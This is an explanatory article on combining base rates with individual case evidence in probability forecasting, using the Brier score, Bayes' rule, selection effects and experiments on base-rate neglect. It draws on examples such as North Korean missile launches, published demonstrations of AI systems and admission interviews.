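# Does adding hand-picked cases to base-rate forecasts hurt calibration?

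## Base rates, individual cases and what calibration measures

A probability forecast usually draws on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and on case evidence, which is information about the particular case or about a single example. Psychologists have studied how people combine the two since the early 1970s, and experienced forecasters commonly advise starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the case. Whether this improves the forecast depends on how informative the case evidence is and how large the adjustment is. Hand-picked cases, which are examples chosen because they are striking or support a conclusion, add a further difficulty. Forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability often combine a trend in test scores with a few hand-picked demonstrations.

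### A forecast made twice

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament that included the question of whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium range or longer between 20 June and 30 September that year. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) use this question as the opening illustration in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, their study of the reasons that contestants in such tournaments wrote down.

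A forecaster can begin by counting past cases. CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launches* (2023), a chronology from a Washington think tank, goes back to 1984. North Korea launched a missile of medium range or longer between 20 June and 30 September in six of the 35 years from 1984 to 2018, which gives a base rate of 17%. If an undated launch in June 1992 took place on or after the 20th, the count is seven years, or 20%. Those 35 years are the reference class, the past cases used to calculate the base rate.

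Suppose the same forecaster then reads two contestants' comments, reported by Karvetski and colleagues. One argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. The other pointed to short-range launches that May and expected more tests, if only to show independence. Kim's summit with Donald Trump in Vietnam had collapsed in February, which fitted this story. If the forecaster finds it persuasive, the forecast might well rise from 20% to 70%.

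North Korea fired only short-range missiles in the period. On 2 October, two days after the question closed, it fired a missile from the sea that some experts classed as medium-range (Kim and Kim, 2019, *North Korea fires missile days before resuming talks with U.S.*, Associated Press). So 20% was the better forecast, but 70% would have looked better if the launch had come slightly earlier. One outcome cannot show which way of forecasting is better, because that takes many forecasts and a way of scoring them.

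### The outside view and the inside view

The forecaster who counts launches is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from a reference class, while the one who reasons about Kim's state of mind is taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the terms with Amos Tversky, traced them to an episode in the 1970s. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls a team writing a school textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could think of none that had finished in less than seven years, though the expert's own estimate minutes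 earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight years, but Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

The hard part is choosing the right class. With the missile question, a forecaster who thinks that Kim Jong Un's rule changed the odds of a launch might count only the summers from 2012 to 2018. Two of those seven summers (29%) had a qualifying launch. Another forecaster might count only the months since the end of November 2017, when North Korea last fired a long-range missile, and find no launches. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the logician John Venn, who described the dilemma in the nineteenth century. A narrower class resembles the case more closely, but it soon contains too few instances for a useful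 count. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reprints Kahneman's advice to look at several classes. If the classes give roughly the same rate, the forecast is probably about right, and if the rates differ, the problem needs more thought.

Beck also points out that a historical frequency is a weaker guide to probability than a proportion in a population. If 5% of people have red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of past years, the chance of a test next year is not necessarily 5%, because governments do not decide on missile tests at random. Beck would therefore depart from the base rate when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and gives inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in any of the previous 30 years, and forecasters who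 relied on that record, including Beck, missed the surge. Beck chose this example with hindsight, so it shows that base rates can mislead but not how often they do.

Forecasters classify trend extrapolation inconsistently. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, include "extrapolating current trends" in their definition of the inside view, which Beck quotes. Many forecasters now count it as part of the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that "outside view" now covers so many methods that people should drop the phrase and name the method they mean. It is clearer to keep trend extrapolation as a separate term, for a forecast that continues a measured rate of change instead of assuming no change.

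### Scoring a hundred forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not (some authors call it discrimination). The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

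Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is each probability and y is each outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. On the missile question, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 70% scores 0.49. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so scores from different studies may not be directly comparable.

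If 20 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 20% chance scores 0.16. A second forecaster finds vivid stories about 40 of the events and raises those forecasts to 70%, leaving the other 60 at 20%. Ten events in each group happen, so the second forecaster scores 0.24, which is 50% worse.

The stories were still informative, since events with a story happened 25% of the time and events without one happened 16.7% of the time. A third forecaster who gives those two probabilities scores about 0.158, slightly better than the base rate alone.

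A standard decomposition shows where the second forecaster went wrong. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives it by comparing three sets of forecasts: the ones actually issued, the same ones after recalibration, and the constant base rate. Recalibrating means replacing each stated probability with the frequency that turned out to go with it, so 70% becomes 25%. The score is then

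Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is 0.16 in the example. Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the issued forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

| Forecaster | 40 questions with a story | 60 without | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
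|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Large adjustment | 70% | 20% | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.240 |
| Matched adjustment | 25% | 16.7% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.158 |

The information in the stories could have improved the score by 0.002, but giving the stories too much weight worsened it by 0.082. With the other 60 forecasts left at 20%, any forecast between 20% and 30% on the story questions would have scored better than the base rate, and anything above 30% would have scored worse.

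The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A story accompanied 10 of the 20 events that happened (50%) and 30 of the 80 that didn't (37.5%), so the ratio is 1.33. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 (20%) by 1.33 gives odds of 1 to 3 (25%). Raising the probability from 20% to 70% would take a ratio of about 9.3. Evidence is diagnostic if its ratio differs from 1, so the stories were weakly diagnostic.

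Calibration should be read together with discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster who always gives 20% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the two tend to pull against each other, and that if two forecasters have equal Brier scores, neither can be ahead on both. Suppose the example is changed so that 18 of the 20 true events are among the 40 questions with a story. The forecaster who gives 70% and 20% is still badly calibrated, since the matching frequencies are 45% and 3.3%, but now scores exactly 0.16, the same as the base-rate forecaster, because the gain in discrimination offsets the whole loss in calibration. An adjustment can therefore hurt calibration without hurting accuracy if the evidence behind it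 is strong enough.

A constant base rate is also a weak benchmark when the data have a trend. Siegert scored a climate model's forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming, using a measure of error similar to the Brier score. The model's resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average and 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, so nearly half of its apparent advantage came from the choice of benchmark.

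### Relevant evidence, irrelevant detail and hand-picked cases

Studies of "case information" often put three things under one name.

Relevant case evidence should change a forecast. In Kahneman's example, the average height is a sensible first guess for a woman from New York City, but the guess should go up if you learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. The cab problem in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) gives a numerical example. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies cab colors correctly 80% of the time. The testimony should raise the probability of a Green cab from 15% to about 41%. The median answer among 35 people was 80%, as if the proportions of cabs didn't matter. They were right to raise the probability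 but raised it much too far, as the second forecaster did with the vivid stories.

Irrelevant detail should not change a forecast, but it can displace the base rate. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of subjects that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group the reverse. One sketch described a man called Dick as able, motivated, well liked, married and without children, none of which helps distinguish an engineer from a lawyer. Without a description, subjects correctly put the probability that someone was an engineer at 30% or 70%, depending on their group. With Dick's description, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

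A hand-picked case differs from both in how it reaches the forecaster. It may be true and relevant. An article on the missile question could accurately recount the summer of 2017, when North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles in July and fired an intermediate-range one in August. A reader who saw only that article would not learn that the CSIS chronology has no dated launch of the kind for 29 of the summers since 1984. How much such a case should change a forecast depends on what happened in it and on how widely the person who picked it searched.

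Kahneman and Tversky's experiments concern added case detail in general, not hand-picked cases. The researchers told subjects that the engineers' and lawyers' sketches had been drawn at random, and the cab problem had only one witness. The 100-question example has the same limit, since nobody in it chooses which stories the forecaster reads.

### Accuracy, correlation, confidence and calibration

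The studies also measure different things. A Brier score measures overall accuracy and, without the decomposition, doesn't show whether a change came from calibration or resolution. Correlation with outcomes can miss miscalibration altogether because it ignores the scale of the forecasts. In the 100-question example, the forecasts of 70% and 20% have a correlation of 0.10 with the outcomes, and so do the forecasts of 25% and 16.7%. A study that reported only correlations would show no difference between the two forecasters and a small benefit from the stories in both cases.

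Kahneman and Tversky had subjects read short sketches of five students and rank nine fields of graduate study by how likely each student was to be in them. They told one group that people get such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 56%, against 70% in the first group, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. People therefore seemed to discount weak evidence somewhat when stating their confidence, but not when ranking the fields. Neither result measures calibration, because the sketches were invented and had no outcomes to check against. Still, giving a first choice a 56% probability after hearing that such choices are right 27% of the time suggests overconfidence.

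Forecasters can also be underconfident, giving probabilities that are less extreme than the results warrant. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports into numbers. They found very good calibration and discrimination, but also underconfidence. For forecasters like these, moving probabilities away from 50% could improve calibration, if the move was in the right direction.

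Several of the best-known results about base rates are correlational. For example, Karvetski and colleagues report that more accurate forecasters mention reference classes more often. The forecasters were contestants who found their own evidence and chose whether to use a base rate, so the correlation cannot establish how a striking case supplied by someone else would affect a given forecaster's calibration.

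## What probability theory says about selected evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a striking case should move a forecast. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), a paper concerned with forensic evidence, describes the rule as a relation between the odds before the evidence, the likelihood ratio and the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a system completes some task either half the time or 5% of the time. Going by similar systems, a forecaster gives the higher rate a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone then picks one attempt at random, and it turns out to be a success. A 50% system would produce this result ten times as often as a 5% system, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. (Turning the odds back into a probability assumes that the two rates are the only possibilities.)

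The evidence here is strong enough to justify this jump. A jump of about the same size ruined the second forecaster's score in the hundred-question example, where the stories had a ratio of only 1.33.

### Why relevant evidence helps on average

If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part, and the second part is zero only when p equals q. Honest probabilities therefore get the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

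Relevant evidence separates cases forecast at 20% into groups with different probabilities. In a group with probability q, a forecaster who stays at 20% has an expected score (0.20 − q)² worse than one who moves to q. A square is never negative, so correctly weighted evidence cannot worsen the expected score. In the example, the random attempt succeeds 14% of the time, which raises the forecast to 71%, and fails 86% of the time, which lowers it to 12%. The expected score improves from 0.160 to 0.117.

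Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Graham Oddie with the general proof for all strictly proper rules, published in 1997. A parallel result, that free evidence never makes decisions worse in expectation, is usually credited to I. J. Good's 1967 paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that result already in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

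The guarantee applies to the average score, not to each case. In Pettigrew's illustration, someone gives sun 10%, wind 40% and rain 50%, and the day is sunny. Learning that it is "sunny or windy" doubles the probabilities of both sun and wind, and the Brier score worsens from 0.407 to 0.427. The average is also calculated from the forecaster's own prior and likelihood ratios. If those are wrong, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the actual score.

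### The selection rule is part of the evidence

Suppose someone throws a fair die and truthfully reports either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to choose between them when the die lands on 3 or 4. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) shows why the probability of a 3 after the report "1, 2, 3 or 4" is one in six, rather than the one in four that seems obvious. In 6,000 throws, the reporter will say "1, 2, 3 or 4" about 3,000 times, and the die will show a 3 on about 500 of those occasions. A forecaster who kept saying 25% would be miscalibrated even though every report was true.

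The two reports overlap, since a 3 or a 4 fits both, and Oddie's theorem does not cover overlapping reports. Pettigrew describes a repair by Miriam Schoenfield, which is to update on having received the report and not only on its content. This restores the guarantee, although philosophers dispute whether people can always do it. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern explain that a forecaster can safely skip this step only if the chance of receiving the report is the same under every possibility that fits it. They conclude that this condition holds rather rarely. It fails for the die because a 1 always leads to the report, while a 3 leads to it only half the time.

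The error can be much larger than the one with the die. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter chose those three flips beforehand, the probability that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. A reader who knows the reporter's rule can work out the right probability in both cases. Without knowing the rule, a reader can be misled even by many examples, because a coin that lands heads 99% of the time still gives about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and someone could report only those.

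Under what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, people should update on everything they know, including how they came to know it. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If small fish can slip through the holes in a net, catching a large fish is not evidence that the pond holds mostly large fish. A common approach takes the net as given and asks how probable the catch was. Kotzen argues instead for treating the net as "just another piece of evidence", because someone may have chosen it for a reason. Suppose an assistant knows what is in the pond and hands over this net only when most of the fish are large. The catch is still uninformative, but the choice of net is strong evidence that most of the fish are large. Likewise, a developer's willingness to let strangers choose the test may be evidence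 that the system is good.

Peter Fisher Epstein argues that the requirement of total evidence leads to mistaken conclusions in several cases he devised. Barrett and Sober (2020) reply in *The Requirement of Total Evidence* that his analysis of the most interesting case is flawed.

### The best of twenty tries

Now suppose the developer ran the system 20 times and published the best result. The published success may look exactly like the randomly chosen one, but the relevant question is how often a system of each kind would have at least one success to show. For n tries,

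likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.5ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

In 20 tries, a system that succeeds 50% of the time almost always produces a success to show, and a system that succeeds 5% of the time produces at least one with 64% probability. The likelihood ratio is about 1.56, so seeing a success raises the probability that the system is the better one from 20% to only about 28%. This is true even if the developer picks at random among the successes, because the failures are still left out.

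| Tries behind the published success | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 71% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 66% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | 1.56 | 28% |
| 50 | 1.08 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 20% |

As the number of tries grows, both kinds of system become certain to produce a success, and the ratio approaches 1.

Among 1,000 systems, 200 are of the 50% kind. After 20 tries, practically all of those will have a success to publish, and so will about 513 of the other 800. A forecaster who sees a published success from each of these 713 systems may give each a 71% chance of being the 50% kind, but only about 28% of them are. The Brier score on those forecasts is 0.390, compared with 0.208 for a forecaster who ignores the demonstrations and says 20%, and 0.202 for one who says 28%. Nearly all the harm comes from using the wrong ratio, and using the right one improves the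 score only slightly over the base rate.

The remaining 287 systems have no success to show, and all of them are of the 5% kind. A forecaster who notices this can give them a near-zero probability of being the better kind, which brings the expected score over all 1,000 systems to 0.144. That is still worse than the 0.117 from seeing one random attempt per system. Selection does not always lose information, however. Seeing the best of three tries would give 0.093, because a system with no success in three tries is probably a poor one. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects*, a philosophy paper, treats selection effects as a matter of degree, since changing how observations are made changes how well the possible observations separate the hypotheses. But readers of published demonstrations seldom learn which systems had no success to show, so they are left with the weak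 evidence in the table.

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, contrast Dawid's 1994 argument that the updated probability already takes in all the data and needs no adjustment with Yekutieli's 2012 reply that this depends on how the selection worked. The running example shows why both have a point. Suppose 1,000 different systems get one try each, and a magazine writes up only the successes. About 100 of the 50% systems succeed and 40 of the 5% systems, so 71% is exactly the right probability that a system in the magazine is a 50% system. No correction is needed because each system had only one try, so the magazine left out no failures by the systems it covers. A correction becomes necessary when someone keeps testing one system until there is a success to report.

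A correction for selection is also necessary when the question is about the whole population. In an example that Rasines and Young adapt from Yekutieli, a university sees the grades only of the students it admitted. It can estimate each admitted student's ability without a correction, but it needs one to estimate the average ability of everyone who sat the exam. It is often unclear which situation applies, and Rasines and Young recommend making the correction.

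The table also depends on the results being simple successes and failures. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) shows that with graded results, such as test scores, the best of many can be more or less informative than a single one, depending on how the scores vary. If the random variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the best of 20 scores is exactly as informative as one score, because picking the best shifts the whole distribution by a fixed amount. Readers can subtract that amount, but only if they know there were 20 scores.

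### When the number of tries is unknown

The reader usually does not know how many tries the developer made. *A Decision-Theoretic Model for Using Scientific Data* (2013) recommends averaging over the ways someone could have obtained the data. Suppose the forecaster thinks one try and 20 tries are equally likely. A 50% system would then produce at least one success 75% of the time, and a 5% system about 35% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.2, which gives a forecast of 35%. That is well below the midpoint between the forecasts for one try (71%) and 20 tries (28%), because a published success is evidence that there were many tries.

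The number of tries may also depend on the system's quality, since a developer with a poor system has to keep trying for longer. If every developer continues until something works, every system ends up with a success and the ratio is exactly 1. Seeing the failures helps far more. If the developer of the 20-try demonstration disclosed that the other 19 attempts had failed, the evidence would favor the 5% rate by about 20,000 to 1.

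Van Ommen and colleagues offer a more cautious method for forecasters who cannot put probabilities on the selection rule. They treat the reporter as an opponent who picks the rule that makes forecasting hardest, and look for the forecast with the smallest expected loss against that opponent. In this example, with no limit on the number of tries, the forecaster should stay at 20%, which guarantees an expected Brier score of 0.160 whatever the developer did. The forecaster then ignores any real information in the demonstration, and Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that reporters rarely try to be as uninformative as possible.

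A forecaster might keep a range, say 20% to 71%, instead of settling on one number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities like these, so such a forecaster can't assume that free evidence is always worth having.

Readers cannot always detect selection from the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which true effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, and researchers report results more often when the true effect is probably positive. The published results then have exactly the same distribution as honest reports from a field where every true effect is positive, although a third of them come from negative effects. Astronomers have a related problem with objects too faint for a survey to detect. KIPAC's course notes *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects* use the term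 truncation for such data, where even the number of missing objects is unknown.

### Whether something can be done at all

Selection doesn't matter when the question is only whether something is possible. A system that cannot do a task will fail however many times it tries, so one verified success shows that it can. A counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture even if a computer checked a billion numbers to find it. Similarly, North Korea's tests in July 2017 showed that it could fire an intercontinental missile, but not how often it would do so.

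The word "verified" is essential here because careful checking removes false alarms. *Always the last place you look!*, a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, distinguishes looking for a known object from searching for an effect that may not exist. Someone who finds lost keys in the tenth drawer has no reason to doubt that they are the keys, but an effect found in the tenth data set is open to doubt because each search is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a task is either impossible or possible with an apparent success in 5% of tries, and that faulty checking produces an apparent success in 1% of tries even if the task is impossible. An apparent success in one randomly chosen try then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the task being possible. The ratio falls to 3.5 if the success was found by searching through 20 tries, and to 1.6 if it was found by searching through 100.

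Forecasters often read that a system has done a task once and raise their probability that it will do the task regularly by next year. The success shows that the system can do the task, but how much it should change an estimate of reliability depends on how many times the system tried.

### Counting a case twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already used. If two newspapers report the same randomly chosen success, a reader who starts at 20% and multiplies the odds by 10 for each report reaches 96%. The correct figure is 71%, the result of multiplying once, because the second report was expected given the first.

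A hand-picked case may already be counted in the base rate. The summer of 2017 is in one of the six launch years that gave 17% for the missile question. A forecaster who starts from 17%, reads an article about that summer and raises the forecast has counted it twice. Counting it as one extra year would raise the forecast only to 19%, or seven launch years out of 36. The error is much larger if the forecaster treats the article as independent evidence about 2019 and weights it by how vivid it is.

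A case in the reference class can still contain new information. The details of 2017 might show that launches follow a breakdown in diplomacy. The forecaster could then look for other summers with a breakdown and count the launches in those. This would base the adjustment on a comparison across the class, using the story only to choose what to compare.

### Selection inside the base rate

A forecast that starts from a base rate still involves selection, because someone has to choose the reference class. The three classes in the previous section gave rates of 17%, 29% and zero for the missile question, and a forecaster with a view to defend could quote whichever best supported it. Picking the most favorable class is the same as publishing the best of several tries. If the true rate is 20% in each of five separate classes of ten cases, the highest of the five observed rates will average about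 35%. The effect is smaller for real classes because they overlap.

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, warn that people who choose comparison cases by judgment tend to pick the ones that come easily to mind. They instead use a fixed rule that matches each company with past companies close to it on one measure, and they use historical data to test which measure gives the most accurate spread of forecasts. Across 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, past operating margins did particularly well. Using a fixed rule limits the forecaster's freedom to choose comparison cases that suit a preferred conclusion.

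Probability theory cannot recover cases that never entered the data. Theising and colleagues report that 97% of the firms in their data set survived one year but only 48% survived ten, so a base rate for ten-year sales growth describes the firms that lasted. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* raises a similar doubt about the finding that stocks outperform bonds over long periods, since most of the available data come from America. An investor who uses that record as the base rate for all stocks may be relying on data from a country that people study partly because its markets did well.

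## Experiments on adding details about the individual case

Bayes' rule determines how much details about an individual case should change a forecast. To measure how much they actually change it, psychologists give people a base rate or another useful predictor, add details about a particular person, and see how the forecasts change. In the experiments below, the researchers invented the person, drew the case at random, or recruited a volunteer. They didn't pick the cases to support a conclusion, so the results concern added detail in general.

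### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect means giving a base rate too little weight after learning something about the individual case. The classic evidence comes from experiments that Kahneman and Tversky wrote up in 1972 and published in a journal in 1973.

Their problem about engineers and lawyers allows a precise check, even though nobody knows how strongly each personality sketch points to an engineer. Each group's odds should equal its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves only the priors:

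(70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4

The 86 subjects who believed that 70 of the 100 people were engineers should therefore have given odds 5.4 times as high as the 85 who believed that 30 were. If the second group gives someone a 50% chance of being an engineer, the first should give 84%. Across the five sketches, the first group's answers averaged 55% and the second group's averaged 50%. This gap was far too small, even though the experimenters offered a bonus for good estimates. But it was statistically significant, so the subjects did not ignore the base rate completely.

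In another problem, Kahneman and Tversky asked 114 psychology graduate students to rank nine fields by how likely a graduate student named Tom W. was to be studying each. Years earlier, a psychologist had described Tom as orderly, mechanical in his writing, fond of science fiction and not much interested in people. More than 95% of the students ranked computer science above humanities and education, though a separate group estimated that 20% of graduate students were in humanities and education and only 7% in computer science. The ranking could still be right if the sketch fitted computer science students about three times as well as humanities and education students. But the students who ranked the fields expected the kind of personality test behind the sketch to identify the right field only 23% of the time.

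Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, which means judging how likely an outcome is by how closely the case resembles it. A third group rated how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field, and their average rankings correlated at 0.97 with the average rankings by likelihood. The experimenters then told the psychology students that Tom was training to teach children with disabilities, and asked them to explain this. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong. Most based their explanation on details in the sketch, such as Tom's "deep moral sense".

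Judging by resemblance also makes numerical predictions too extreme. If a predictor has a correlation of r with the outcome, the best predictions vary only r times as much as the outcomes do. Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict the grade averages of ten invented students from percentile scores. One group heard that the scores described the students' grades. A second group heard that they came from a test of mental concentration whose results varied with mood and sleep, and a third that they came from a test of humor. Each percentile point raised the predicted grade average by 0.030 points in the first group and 0.029 in the second, as if the unreliable test were as good as the grades. The humor group was more cautious, at 0.022, but that slope would make sense only if the correlation between humor and grades were above 0.70.

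The clearest case involved experienced assessors on the Israeli army's Officer Selection Board. They predicted the final officer school grades of over 200 candidates, knowing from earlier research that their assessments correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with results. Their predictions nevertheless had almost the same distribution as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures. If the correlation was 0.3, candidates they placed two standard deviations above average would have finished only 0.6 standard deviations above it, on average. This is a form of miscalibration, though the assessors predicted grades, not probabilities.

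### How general is the neglect?

Psychologists often test base-rate neglect with problems like this one. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone with a positive result has about a 15% chance of having the disease, but a person who ignores the base rate will give a much higher number. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence came from problems with very low base rates and highly accurate tests. They tested a wider range of problems and found the same overall pattern.

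They also found two groups of participants, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely took it into account. The first group's answers fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the problem, and the second group's fitted Bayes' rule. An average answer halfway between the base rate and the case evidence may therefore not describe anyone. In a forecasting team with both kinds of people, a striking case might badly mislead some members while others still give roughly the right probability.

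Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, retested the engineer and lawyer problem because they doubted that everyone sees it as a problem in revising probabilities. They treat random sampling as crucial, since the base rate of 30% applies to a sketch only if someone drew it at random from the 100. Subjects who suspect that a psychologist chose sketches of typical engineers have some reason to discount the 30%. The same doubt is reasonable with a real hand-picked case, because the person presenting it chose it.

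Chan and Feldman have undertaken a registered replication of the 1973 work, in which reviewers approve the methods before anyone knows the results. The final results do not appear to be out. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of a register of attempts to repeat earlier research, listed 64 studies from that decade in November 2026. It included one successful replication of Tversky and Kahneman's other 1973 paper, on judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, but did not list the paper on prediction. The register is far from complete, so this absence is little evidence about whether the original numbers would replicate. Stengard and colleagues' experiments support the general effect but used different problems.

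### The dilution effect

Irrelevant details can also weaken people's use of good evidence, which psychologists call dilution. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated this effect in 1981. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes such experiments, in which people made confident guesses about a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned an irrelevant detail, such as how many plants he kept, their guesses moved back toward the average.

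Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people would avoid this error if they had to justify their judgments. They told half of their 160 undergraduates to expect a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions, and promised the other half anonymity. Each predicted the grade average of a student called Robert, then judged how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser. Some received only useful facts, such as Robert's study hours. Others also read that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month, or that David had hurt his back skiing. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each extra fact to be of no value.

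The irrelevant facts pulled predictions toward the average, and expecting an interview made this effect much stronger. The table gives the predictions' average distance from the midpoint, which the experimenters had told subjects to use if they had no useful information. The midpoint was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David.

| Prediction | Useful facts only | With irrelevant facts |
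|---|---|---|
| Robert's grades, anonymous | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Robert's grades, interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| David's risk, anonymous | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| David's risk, interview expected | 2.55 | 0.45 |

Students who expected an interview might simply have been cautious. Tetlock and Boettger checked this by giving some students additional useful facts that supported the same prediction, for example that Robert studied 31 hours a week and also loved his courses. With those facts, students who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than anonymous students, so they were not avoiding extremes in general. They seem to have tried harder to use all the information they were given. In written comments, one student decided that Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign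 of superficiality.

These results are tentative because each figure in the table comes from only about 20 people. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size, so the real pull toward the average may be weaker than it appears in the table.

Dilution does not necessarily make forecasts worse. Robert and David were invented, so there were no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Tetlock and Boettger note that dilution is clearly an error in experiments with marbles and urns, where the correct probability is known. With study hours the correct prediction is not known, and a student who works 31 hours a week may do only slightly better than average. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made predictions that were too extreme for the evidence, and dilution, even if it is a mistake, might correct such predictions by pulling them toward the average.

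### Interviews and real grades

Interviews offer a better test because researchers can compare the predictions with what happened later, and they have a long record of adding little to predictions. In 1979 a law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that these students did about as well as the ones the school had preferred, both in medical school and in the year after it. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) describe this case in *Belief in the unstructured interview* and then ask whether interviews can make predictions worse.

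In their first study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and predicted that person's grade average for a particular semester. Before predicting, they learned the interviewee's earlier grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor. Sixty-eight of them also predicted the grades of a second student they did not meet, using only the earlier grades and some background information.

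Predictions made without an interview had a correlation of 0.61 with the real grades, compared with 0.31 for predictions made after an interview. The interviewers would have done better by copying down the earlier grade average, which had a correlation of 0.65.

In two of the three conditions, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers. In one of those two conditions, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through and instead chose each answer using the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was "yes" or the first option, and otherwise it was "no" or the second. None of the interviewers' questions exposed the trick. On a four-point scale, interviewers who received some random answers rated the usefulness of their information at 3.31, compared with 3.00 for those who received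 truthful answers to the same type of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. Neither these differences nor the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

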